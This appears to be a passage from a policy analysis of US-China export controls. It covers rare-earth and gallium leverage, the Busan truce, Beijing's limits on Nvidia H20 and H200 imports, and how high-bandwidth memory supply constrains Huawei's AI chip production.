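US chip controls work slowly because Chinese companies keep the chips they have and fall behind only as their rivals move to better ones. They can also use weaker Chinese chips or get American ones by other routes. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from renting data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips. A company short of magnets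 has fewer options. Johnston notes that some uses of heavy rare earths have substitutes, but these generally work less well, and that gallium-based chips have no effective substitute in many defence uses.

Either government can suspend a control by publishing a notice, but a Chinese suspension does not guarantee deliveries. After Busan, the White House said that China's new general licences, which cover repeated shipments, would amount to the "de facto removal" of controls imposed since 2023. China began granting these licences to some exporters in December 2025, but Hart and Funaiole found in May 2026 that Chinese gallium was still barely reaching the United States. AXT, which makes the gallium arsenide wafers on which some chips are built, had reported that Beijing had not yet approved any permits for its American customers. Magnet shipments to the United States have been closer to earlier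 levels, averaging 504 tonnes a month in the first eight months of 2026, against 621 tonnes in 2024, according to The Business Times' *China rare earth magnet exports to US drop before Xi-Trump meet* (2026).

China can also take back its concession more effectively than Washington can, because carmakers need new magnets every month, while a chip sold to China keeps working for years. In SupplyChainBrain's *Trump Touts Rare-Earth Win in Talks Showing Xi's Strong Hand* (2025), former State Department official Chris McGuire argued that the truce's pause on new controls "benefits China more than the United States" because US controls are narrowly drawn and need frequent updating to stay effective.

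China therefore has more leverage in the short run, but that leverage could well weaken with use, because each shortage gives buyers a reason to depend less on China. After China restricted rare-earth exports in 2010, Japan's government and manufacturers worked together to use less, and the IEA puts the country's demand 30% below its 2010 level.

### How soon could other suppliers replace China?

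Current estimates suggest that countries outside China will not be able to meet their own demand for rare earths soon. The IEA calculates that China's share of refining fell from over 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025, and projects 70% in 2035 if planned projects open on time. The shortfall is smaller in mining than in later stages. Existing mines outside China, with their planned expansions, would meet about half of non-Chinese demand in 2035, while existing refineries would meet a quarter and magnet plants well under a fifth. The IEA estimates that closing the gap would take about $60 billion of investment over ten years. Few companies outside China make the necessary processing equipment, and delivery can take several years.

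Washington has started to fund some of this. In August 2025 the Pentagon lent $150 million for a plant to separate heavy rare earths at Mountain Pass in California, and that November a US development agency approved a $465 million loan to expand production at a mine in Brazil. Hart and Funaiole expect no new gallium plant to reach full capacity before mid-2027. The largest American gallium project, in Louisiana, is worth $450 million and relies on a refinery that runs entirely on Jamaican ore, according to SMM's *US Gallium Strategy Remains Heavily Dependent on Jamaican Bauxite* (2026).

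In November 2026 Trump told reporters in Manila that the United States would catch China in rare-earth production "within 10 months", as Gulf News' *Quad's big critical minerals push* (2026) reports. US mines produced 51,000 tonnes in 2025 and China's produced 270,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains*. Ten months seems too short to close that gap even in mining, the easiest stage.

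Stockpiles could help sooner. The IEA estimates a net operating cost of only about $200 million to store a year's worth of exposed magnet-material imports for all countries outside China. The United States has launched Project Vault, a $12 billion mineral reserve, but Hart and Funaiole warn that large government purchases during a shortage could push prices up further.

The truce may slow the search for alternatives. Chris Kennedy of Bloomberg Economics argues that calm periods bring back cheap Chinese material and make the problem feel less urgent. Experts quoted by S&P Global (2026) fear that if Beijing eased its controls, lower prices could ruin the Western mines and refineries that Washington is funding. From 1 January 2027, however, American defence companies will no longer be allowed to buy Chinese magnets, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026).

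### What is in force now

The minerals ban and the October 2025 rules are both on hold, but the two suspensions end on different days.

| Chinese control | Introduced | Position on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium | 2023 | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
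| Ban on dual-use exports to US military users | December 2024 | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths and related magnets | April 2025 | In force; some exporters hold general licences |
| Wider rare-earth rules, including foreign-made goods | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Licences for advanced legged robots and their parts | November 2026 | Start on 29 December 2026 |

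Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry announced the later date on 24 November. The tariff truce also ends on the earlier date. In Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington think tank, said that the extension suspended restrictions aimed at the United States but did not dismantle China's export control system.

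The robot rules extend that system to finished machines. A legged robot will need an export licence if it meets any of several thresholds, such as weighing at least 80 kilograms with its batteries or moving at 20 kilometres an hour, according to Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots* (2026). The rules also cover powerful joints, robot operating systems and software for training robots. Chinese companies made 97% of the humanoid robots shipped in the first three quarters of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026). American robot makers also depend on Chinese parts. A set of actuators, the motorised units that move a humanoid's limbs, cost about $22,000 from China in 2025 and $58,000 from elsewhere, according to UA.News' *China to restrict exports of robots and components from December 29* (2026).

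Beijing cites national security, and the rules look more like a reply to July's US restrictions on foreign robots than to chip controls. But they start twelve days before the truce expires, so China could offer to delay them.

### Did China force the concession?

The Wire China (2025) wrote that the rare-earth restrictions "forced Washington to delay" the affiliates rule. Washington also had other reasons to want a truce that autumn. American soybean farmers needed Chinese buyers, and China agreed at Busan to buy 12 million tonnes that season and at least 25 million a year for the next three years, according to Fortune (2025). The Supreme Court was about to hear a case that could have thrown out most of Trump's new tariffs, so he had reason to settle while they were still in place. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that he also wanted a broader accord, possibly with Chinese investment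 in the United States.

These motives explain why Trump wanted a truce better than they explain why he included a chip rule in it. Rare earths very probably explain why the rule was suspended. For soybeans, Trump could offer concessions on tariffs and port fees, and he offered both. Before the summit he had also threatened a further 100% tariff, but he dropped the threat without getting China to withdraw its rare earth controls. According to gCaptain (2025), the Beijing consultancy Hutong Research wrote days before the two presidents met that China had pushed to delay those controls in return for suspension of the affiliates rule, although Hutong did not say how it knew.

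"Forced" is still too strong. Emily Kilcrease sees Busan as a mutual de-escalation, and the German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi Summit* supports that view. Washington had also shown that it could hold out, keeping its controls on memory and chipmaking machines through eleven months of China's gallium ban. Perhaps the ban hurt less than the magnet shortage, or perhaps Washington cared more about those controls than about a rule it had only just issued. It is unclear from the record which explanation is right, but either way China's leverage worked only on the newest controls.

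McGuire saw the October rules as an attempt to deter any further US controls. If he was right, they failed in November 2026, when BIS restricted remote access to AI chips. Beijing could have retaliated by letting the suspension of the minerals ban lapse on 27 November, but it extended the suspension. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University in Shanghai thinks China is keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce for now, and could escalate again if the next US chip rule goes further.

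## What does China want?

On technology, Beijing has most consistently asked Washington to stop adding controls. It also wants relief from several existing ones, including those that hold back China's own chipmakers. It has been less keen on the finished chips that Washington is willing to let China buy. Chinese officials discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 in 2025 and have kept most of the approved H200s out of mainland China in 2026, even though Chinese AI companies are short of computing power.

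### Requests and objections

Chinese officials seldom publish their requests. In public they mostly object to US actions, and accounts of more specific requests come from journalists, consultants and former US officials. Public objections are weak evidence of what China would give up to get a control lifted, because a ministry can object without conceding anything. Private requests are better evidence, but the people who describe them to reporters may have their own motives.

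| What China wants | Evidence | US response so far |
|---|---|---|
| No new controls | The Commerce Ministry says publicly that new chip rules go against what Trump and Xi agreed. | BIS restricted remote access in November 2026. |
| An end to the affiliates rule | The ministry published the US suspension among the Busan terms. A Beijing consultancy says China offered to delay rare-earth controls in return. | BIS suspended the rule until 10 January 2027. |
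| Fewer Entity List restrictions | Chinese ministries criticise the list publicly. | BIS added no companies for thirteen months, then listed seven in November 2026. |
| Relief on HBM | The Commerce Ministry objected publicly in 2024. The press reported a private request in 2025. | None |
| Access to chipmaking machines | The Commerce Ministry objected publicly in 2024. Former US officials describe a broader private demand. | None |

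China's Commerce Ministry objected to the December 2024 package's controls on chipmaking equipment and memory chips, and to its listing of 136 Chinese organisations. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese negotiators had asked for relief on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The evidence on chipmaking machines is less direct. At AI safety talks in Geneva in May 2024, Chinese officials tied progress to the removal of the controls that began in 2022, according to former Biden administration officials cited by The Korea Times. Those controls cover machines as well as chips.

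Beijing has since become quieter about the older controls. Xi brought them up regularly with Joe Biden, according to Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution. Greer says Chinese officials did not mention them at talks on AI in New York in September 2026. He has an interest in saying so, but China's list of results from that month's summit also left them out.

China still responds sharply to new controls. On 17 November 2026, the day after BIS issued its remote-access rule, the Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents. It threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The Foreign Ministry accused the United States of "long-arm jurisdiction", that is, applying US law to trade between other countries.

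Trump probably never agreed to what the ministry describes. The Busan terms it published suspended particular measures and did not include a general promise not to issue others. Paul Triolo thinks Beijing probably sought such assurances at the September summit. If it did, the November rule suggests it either failed to get them or got them from people who could not bind the rest of the US government.

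### What else Xi wants from Trump

Xi has to weigh chips against other things he wants, starting with lower tariffs. US officials are investigating overcapacity in Chinese manufacturing under Section 301, a law that allows tariffs on countries whose trade practices Washington judges unfair. Greer expects to finish the investigation by the end of the year. The Straits Times, citing people familiar with the details, reports that any new tariffs would not push the overall rate above the level agreed with China. Even so, Beijing has good reason to keep the talks friendly until it sees the result.

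Xi also wants stable relations before the Communist Party's leadership congress in 2027, where most observers expect him to win a fourth term. Another trade war would be a distraction while he is still purging senior officials. On 24 November China opened an investigation into a member of the Politburo, the party's leadership body. It was the fourth such investigation in this political cycle.

Taiwan almost certainly matters more to Beijing than any export control. When Xi met Biden in Lima in November 2024, he named Taiwan as one of four red lines. Another was China's right to development, which Chinese officials also invoke against technology controls. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Xi wanted Trump to say that the United States "opposes" Taiwanese independence, instead of the usual American wording that it does not support independence. Xi would probably give up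 much of what he wants on chips in return for that change.

Beijing's actions in November 2026 suggest how it ranks these aims. It threatened countermeasures over the remote-access rule, but a week later it extended the suspension of its minerals ban. A subsidiary of China Southern Airlines then agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, said Beijing was "having some patience" while Washington decided what it wanted. He added that China could still act later, depending on how much the US measures hurt Chinese companies.

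### The H20 inquiry

In July 2025 Washington let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 to China. But about two weeks later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and data security, summoned the company. It told Nvidia to explain the chip's security risks and submit proof, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

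The regulator was worried about "backdoors", hidden features that would let an outsider control a chip or extract information from it. It said that US lawmakers had called for exported chips to include tracking functions, and that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia could already track its chips and shut them down remotely. It also cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information (TRT World, 2025). Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors in a statement quoted in CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*.

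The first reason was sound, because a bill then before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. The second was hearsay, and the regulator cited no test of its own in its statement. But the inquiry could affect sales without proving anything, because a Chinese company that bought H20s after the summons risked having to explain the purchase to its own government. Officials also urged companies to avoid the chip, particularly for government work. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* links the chip's cool reception to Beijing's wariness of US control over its chip supply.

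### How few H200s China let in

The gap between what Washington allowed and what China accepted was even wider for the H200. By May 2026, BIS had approved about a quarter of the 3.4 million AI chips that companies asked to sell to China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approved chips were H200s and AMD's comparable MI325X. Deliveries began only after May, and in July Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told the committee that they were still very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*.

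That month Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training models. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, and officials wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference (running finished models). The technology publication The Information reported these terms, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. By November several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, while about 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval.

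On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping H200s or related chips to China and had no current plans to resume. It had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That figure seems too low for the estimated stockpile of 600,000 chips, because it works out to $4,000 each and an H200 costs several times as much. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the Hong Kong chips as sales to China in that quarter, or the stockpile estimate, which comes from two unnamed people, is too high.

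Kress did not explain the halt. Chinese import limits alone could account for it, since Nvidia had little reason to add to a stockpile its customers could not collect. But she announced it during the Megaspeed scandal, when US lawmakers were demanding tighter controls, so their pressure may have contributed.

### Why turn down chips that companies want?

Chinese officials might be restricting the H200 to protect domestic chipmakers, to guard against dependence on US chips and hidden functions in them, or to hold out for better chips. The restrictions best fit the aim of protecting domestic chipmakers, but a fear of dependence fits nearly as well.

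Chinese chipmakers need orders from companies like Alibaba and Tencent to pay for new designs and factories. These orders also give programmers a reason to adapt their software to Huawei's chips instead of writing it for CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI developers use. If officials mainly want to protect Chinese chipmakers, we would expect them to restrict Nvidia's chips most where Chinese chips are good enough, and less where they are not. The July terms roughly fit this pattern, allowing some H200s for training, where the Chinese alternatives are still weaker, and steering inference towards Chinese processors.

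Beijing also adopted its policy of self-reliance before the H200 offer, so the policy did not begin as a tactic for dealing with that offer. In October 2025, about six weeks before Trump approved the H200, the Communist Party published its recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets economic priorities for 2026 to 2030. The Party called for extraordinary measures to achieve decisive breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies.

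Beijing has good reason to fear dependence on American chips. Washington stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, and a company that had planned a data centre around the chip could do nothing about either decision. US officials have also said openly that they want China to depend on American products. The day after Nvidia announced the H20's return, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the aim was to sell enough for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". The Standard reports that Chinese policymakers see reliance on US chips as a weakness in their supply chain. A small quota for training limits that risk, because a company that loses access to new H200s can still run its models on Chinese chips.

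Beijing's desire to reduce its dependence on foreign chips is hard to separate from its desire to protect Chinese chipmakers, since a domestic industry is its remedy for dependence. But a government worried only about dependence could let companies stockpile foreign chips while sales were legal. Beijing has instead left hundreds of thousands of H200s in Hong Kong, which suggests that protecting demand for Chinese chips is a separate goal.

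Fear of hidden functions is a weaker explanation. If officials believed that Washington could shut down Nvidia's chips remotely, they probably wouldn't let China's leading AI companies train models on them. But the fear may grow. US lawmakers are trying to attach the Chip Security Act to this year's NDAA, and Nvidia now requires some cloud companies outside the United States to verify where its chips are, according to Lau and colleagues. A Chinese security official could easily see location checks as a step towards remote shutdown, even though the two are very different.

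The evidence that China was bargaining is mostly timing. China gave the H20 a cold reception, and within five months Trump had approved the much stronger H200. The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* reports that some Chinese buyers showed little interest in 2025 in the RTX 6000D, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to meet US limits, partly because they hoped Washington would allow something more powerful.

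But the Chinese government behaved differently from those companies, which were deciding what to buy. When the better chip arrived, Beijing restricted it as well. Beijing may have been holding out for Blackwell, although Chinese officials have not said so. When a reporter asked on 23 November whether China was in talks to buy less advanced US chips, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that China had already made its position on export controls clear, according to Global Times. An offer of Blackwell chips would test whether Beijing was holding out for them, but Washington has not made one.

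Beijing wants to decide for itself which chips enter China, in what numbers and for how long. Import limits are one way to do that, and US export controls take the decision away. China's objections to those controls are therefore more consistent with its own import limits than they appear.

### Has China lost interest in a chip concession?

Foreign suppliers are losing ground in China. In June 2026 the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce forecast that their share of the country's AI server market would fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026. The share of Chinese suppliers, led by Huawei and Cambricon, would rise from 46% to 56%, and the share of chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves would rise from 20% to 23% (Deng, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, 2026). By August TrendForce expected domestic products to take nearly 90% of the narrower market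 for high-end AI chips (*China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy*, 2026).

IDC, another research company, estimated that Chinese chipmakers had only about 41% of the market for AI accelerator servers in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026). TrendForce's figures for the same year imply 66%, including chips that internet companies designed themselves. The two firms presumably define the market differently. They agree on the direction, but the gap is a reason not to treat 21% as precise.

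A rising market share for Chinese chipmakers also does not show that China has enough chips. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026) cites 2025 figures of about 4 million AI chips supplied to China, 2.36 million of them from Nvidia and AMD. If those two companies had sold nothing and Chinese output had stayed the same, the Chinese share would have risen from 41% to 100%, but China would have had less than half as many new chips.

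To supply 90% of a market of that size, Chinese companies would need to make about 2.2 times as many chips in 2026 as in 2025, an increase of about 120%. TrendForce expects shipments of high-end Chinese chips to grow by more than 83%, which might not be enough. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, expects growth of 136%, which would be enough. Both forecasts, however, cover a narrower category of chips. Even that many chips would not fully replace the lost computing power, because Chinese chips are generally weaker than the best American ones. Demand is also growing.

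China is already short of AI chips. In May 2026 The Standard reported that many Chinese AI companies had been rationing access to their models. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA's report on the Hong Kong stockpile. A server with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan.

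Chinese companies are also placing large orders for weaker Nvidia products that US rules allow them to buy. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list price. The card performs about as well as the RTX 6000D, which drew little interest from Chinese buyers a year earlier. One person familiar with the orders told Reuters that Nvidia expected to deliver only 5% to 10% of what customers had requested, so some may have ordered more than they need in the hope of a larger allocation. Even so, the companies want the cards mainly for inference, the task for which Beijing has been promoting Chinese chips.

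Reactions to the remote-access rule show the same gap between public confidence and commercial need. Chinese experts said the rule would not stop the country's steady progress in AI, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. Tencent president Martin Lau said it "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Lau's remark is more persuasive because a company president has little to gain from telling investors that a US rule will hurt.

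The government itself objected sharply to the rule, even though it was turning away H200s. One likely reason is that renting let Chinese companies use the best American chips without using up the import quotas or putting foreign hardware in data centres where Beijing wants Chinese chips.

Beijing's interest in buying finished chips has probably fallen since 2023, although Chinese companies' interest has not. Washington would therefore probably get little in return for offering more H200s. Beijing would value looser controls on memory and chipmaking machines far more, because they would help Chinese factories make more chips, while imported H200s would take customers from those factories.

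## Why did China ask for memory chips?

The best evidence that Beijing wants memory more than finished chips is a Financial Times report of 10 August 2025. Its unnamed sources said Chinese officials had told experts in Washington that they wanted looser controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as part of a trade deal, before a possible meeting between Trump and Xi. The White House, the State Department and China's foreign ministry did not immediately comment, according to Malay Mail's *China wants US to ease AI chip restrictions before possible Trump-Xi summit*.

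Officials spoke to experts, and people who knew about those conversations spoke to a journalist. This doesn't establish that a Chinese negotiator made the request to an American one. A month later, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said that China had asked US officials directly during the trade talks. The report may have relied on the Financial Times for this.

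Still, the request is plausible. China's Commerce Ministry publicly objected to the memory controls in 2024, and Chinese chip designers were running short of HBM. At the time, Beijing was discouraging purchases of Nvidia's H20 while asking for the memory Huawei needed to make its own processors.

Beijing did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC's factories, which also suggested to Patel and colleagues that memory was the tightest limit on Chinese chip production. They may be reading too much into a second-hand account, since officials could have made other requests that nobody passed on. They themselves add that Beijing also wanted looser controls on the tools for making HBM.

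### How stacked memory feeds a processor

An AI processor has a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, and memory, which holds the model's numbers and delivers them to the logic die. Ordinary computer memory, called DRAM, connects to the processor through a circuit board. To make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), manufacturers stack DRAM dies and put the stack beside the logic die. Both sit on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with fine copper wiring, and thousands of short wires carry data between them, according to a 2026 analysis of Huawei's chips by the research group Epoch AI. A stack of HBM3E, a recent version, has a connection 1,024 bits wide, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

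The connection has to be wide because a fast processor can easily run out of data. According to *SGEMM-cube* (2025), a paper on programming Huawei's processors, Nvidia's H100 can do 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and its memory can deliver 3.35 trillion bytes a second. The H100 must therefore do about 295 operations for every byte it fetches, or part of it will sit idle. The older A100 needs only about 153.

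Writing an answer for a single user falls far short of that. For each new word, the chip must read the model's numbers from memory again. A 16-bit number takes up two bytes, and the chip uses it for one multiplication and one addition, so it does about one operation per byte. An H100 working like this would use roughly 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity. Operators get around this by answering many users at once, so the chip can use each number it reads for all of them. But the chip must also store and reread the earlier text of each conversation, which takes more memory.

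Reading a user's prompt is less demanding on memory than writing an answer, because the chip can process many words together. Huawei has designed two versions of its newest processor around this difference, using the same logic die with different memory. The Ascend 950PR, meant for reading prompts, has memory that delivers 1.6 trillion bytes a second, while the Ascend 950DT, meant for writing answers, has HBM that delivers 4 trillion. Epoch AI thinks Huawei did this to save its scarce HBM for the work that needs it most.

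HBM is scarce partly because it is hard to make. A factory etches deep holes into each memory wafer, fills them with copper to carry signals between layers, and grinds the wafer to a few hundredths of a millimetre thick. It then cuts out the dies and bonds them into a stack in exact alignment. A single bad layer can spoil the stack. If each layer of an eight-layer stack comes out right 96% of the time, about 72% of the stacks will work (0.96⁸), but if the rate per layer is 85%, about 27% will.

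Factories test dies before stacking them, so the real calculation is more complicated, but these results are close to reported yields (the share of output that meets specifications). People in the industry put SK Hynix at about 70% and CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, at 20% to 30% for HBM3E, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*.

Three companies make nearly all of the world's HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and the American company Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research figures cited by The Standard. Because US rules also apply to the two South Korean companies, Washington could cut off most of China's supply with a single regulation.

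### What the December 2024 rule covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China. BIS explained that Chinese AI chips relied on imported HBM and that it wanted to slow China's attempts to produce such chips domestically. China's 2025 request for HBM therefore went against the main purpose of the control.

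The rule covers memory with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. This is the data a stack can deliver each second, divided by its area. The 950DT's four stacks deliver about 1,000 gigabytes a second each. A stack of that speed would fall outside the rule only if it covered at least 500 square millimetres, and real stacks are far smaller. BIS said that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit. It chose density instead of total speed so that companies could not avoid the rule by using more, smaller stacks.

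The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumes denial when a company headquartered in China applies to import high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but presumes approval for foreign companies' operations there. A Chinese company also needs a licence to receive HBM at a subsidiary abroad. The bureau's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* (2025) makes a narrow exception for slower memory. Companies from the United States and certain allied countries may send HBM below 3.3 gigabytes a second per square millimetre to packaging plants in China that belong to American or allied companies. The sender must track the stacks and report any it cannot account for.

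The memory rule does not apply to HBM that a manufacturer has packaged with a processor, as long as the package's main function is processing. BIS applies its processor limits to the whole package instead. An H200 licensed for sale to China can therefore include its HBM, but BIS would almost certainly refuse a Chinese company a licence for the same stacks on their own. Attaching the stacks to a simple control chip does not exempt them, because BIS still treats the result as memory.

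The treatment of packaged memory may also help smugglers disguise HBM. Patel and colleagues reported that Samsung HBM had reached China attached to processors that did not work. They believed this trade had stopped after they exposed it, though other routes might remain.

BIS announced the rule on 2 December 2024 but did not require companies to comply with the HBM controls until 31 December. Patel and colleagues calculate that Samsung sent China 7 million stacks in those four weeks. They estimate that China bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in total, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Much of what Huawei has built since then has depended on that stockpile.

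### From stacks to processors

A processor needs a fixed number of HBM stacks, so the supply of memory limits how many processors a company can build. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's most capable AI chip in 2025, needs eight. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), which describes Huawei's computing system for the chip, confirms that the chip's two logic dies share eight stacks. Epoch AI lists 128 gigabytes of memory for the chip and 16 gigabytes for each stockpiled stack, which also implies eight stacks per chip.

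One million stacks would therefore allow Huawei to build at most 125,000 of these processors. If it lost a fifth of them during assembly, as Epoch AI assumes, it would have 100,000. The table applies the same calculation to published estimates without subtracting any losses.

| Supply of HBM | Stacks | Stacks per processor | Most processors possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1 million | 8 | 125,000 |
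| Foreign HBM that China had bought, according to Patel and colleagues | 13 million | 8 | 1,625,000 |
| CXMT's output in 2026, as Patel and colleagues forecast in 2025 | about 2 million | 8 | about 250,000 |
| Chinese HBM in Huawei's 2026 processors, implied by Epoch AI's estimate | about 960,000 | 4 | about 240,000 |

Most of the foreign stockpile is now gone. Epoch AI assumes Huawei got 80% of it, or 10.4 million stacks. By the end of 2025, Huawei had used the memory in roughly 610,000 910Cs and 300,000 of the older 910B, which has half as much memory. With assembly losses, that would have taken about 7.6 million stacks, leaving 2.8 million, enough for another 280,000 910Cs. Epoch AI raises this to 430,000 because it thinks smuggled memory replaced part of the stockpile in 2025, and it expects Huawei to use up the rest in 2026.

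Huawei must then rely on Chinese memory and whatever it can smuggle. Epoch AI estimates that CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, can supply enough HBM for about 240,000 Ascend 950DTs this year. Patel and colleagues forecast almost the same number of processors but expected them to need about twice as much HBM, because the 950DT takes four stacks instead of eight. Their forecast covered everything CXMT would make, while Epoch AI's covers only Huawei's share.

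Even 240,000 may be too many. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, published by Tom's Hardware on 25 November 2026, reported that no Chinese manufacturer could yet produce HBM in volume. XMC has been building an HBM line since early 2024, but nobody has confirmed any output. *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*, also from Tom's Hardware, reported that CXMT had planned to start mass production in 2026 of HBM3, an older version than HBM3E. In late October, CXMT was still preparing for limited production of HBM3E. The company has said little publicly about its HBM work, and its stock market prospectus lists no HBM project, so outside estimates rest largely on anonymous sources.

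Huawei appears to have found a way to build more processors without HBM. Epoch AI expects it to make about 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, half of them 950PRs. Huawei describes the 950PR's memory as its own kind of HBM and does not name the manufacturer. Epoch AI thinks the memory is closer to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower type. The chip has half the memory speed of the 910C, and a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the logic dies to be HBM.

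If that is right, Huawei got around part of the shortage by accepting slower memory. Patel and colleagues had predicted that it would make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM, so the substitution made a real difference to the number of chips, though less to their total computing power. Epoch AI estimates that all 1.5 million are equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of what it expects Nvidia to ship this year.

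### Would memory help China more than finished chips?

Importing either H200s or HBM would give China more computing power, but H200s take sales away from Huawei, while HBM would let Huawei build more processors to sell to the same customers.

One person told the Financial Times that relaxing the memory controls "would be a gift to Huawei and SMIC", the chipmaker that manufactures Huawei's logic dies (Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks*, 2025). H200 sales would not be such a gift, and Huawei has good reason to dislike them. Greer said in May 2026 that Chinese officials sometimes see advanced US technology as a threat to the growth of their own industry (The Standard's *Chip export controls not major topic in China talks*).

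Huawei would not need an enormous amount of memory to match the computing power of the nearly 880,000 H200s and similar chips that BIS has approved for Chinese buyers. An H200 has about the same computing power as an H100, and Epoch AI rates Huawei's 950DT at roughly half an H100, so Huawei would need about 1.8 million 950DTs, which would take about 7 million stacks of memory. Samsung sent China that many in December 2024 alone, although most were an older type that does not fit the 950DT.

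This assumes that Huawei could get enough logic dies. Patel and colleagues thought it could. They forecast that in 2026 Huawei would make about 300,000 910Cs with the HBM available to it, and more than 5 million if it had memory for every advanced logic die. The higher figure looks optimistic, because a processor also needs advanced packaging, and 5 million 910Cs would need 40 million HBM stacks. Epoch AI allows that logic dies or packaging could run short before memory does. The first few million stacks would probably help Huawei most, and after that it would run into other limits.

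A memory concession would also be harder for Washington to measure. When BIS licenses an H200, it knows how much computing power China will get. The computing power China gets from a stack of HBM depends on what Huawei builds with it. One million stacks are enough for 125,000 processors if each takes eight and 250,000 if each takes four, and Huawei could pair the same amount of memory with a better logic die next year. If Washington later withdrew the concession, Chinese companies would keep any stacks they had stored, as they did after the 2024 rule.

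However, much less spare HBM is available now than when Samsung was selling it to China. Samsung had spare HBM in 2024 because it had failed to win orders from Western makers of AI processors. In 2026 SK Hynix told investors that demand was "overwhelming supply", and Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia takes about half of the world's output. Nvidia is reportedly considering putting less memory in a future flagship chip because of the shortage.

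A stack sold to Huawei today would therefore quite likely be one that Nvidia or another American customer could not buy. If BIS protected US customers' orders, as it does with the H200, China might get very little, although Chinese buyers would probably outbid others for whatever was left.

### Will Chinese memory make the concession worthless?

If CXMT can soon make enough HBM for Huawei, Beijing has little reason to make concessions for access to foreign HBM, and might even restrict imports. Imported HBM would take customers from CXMT, much as H200s take customers from Huawei, and one of The Standard's sources expects CXMT's HBM3E to cost more than foreign equivalents. Imports posed little threat to CXMT in August 2025, when it had almost no HBM to sell.

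CXMT is expanding its HBM production. SemiAnalysis estimates, which Epoch AI uses, show the company devoting 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. A packaging plant in Shanghai, worth at least $2.5 billion, is due at the end of this year. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, and that the ratio will fall to 11 in 2028. By then the weaker design of Huawei's chips will matter more.

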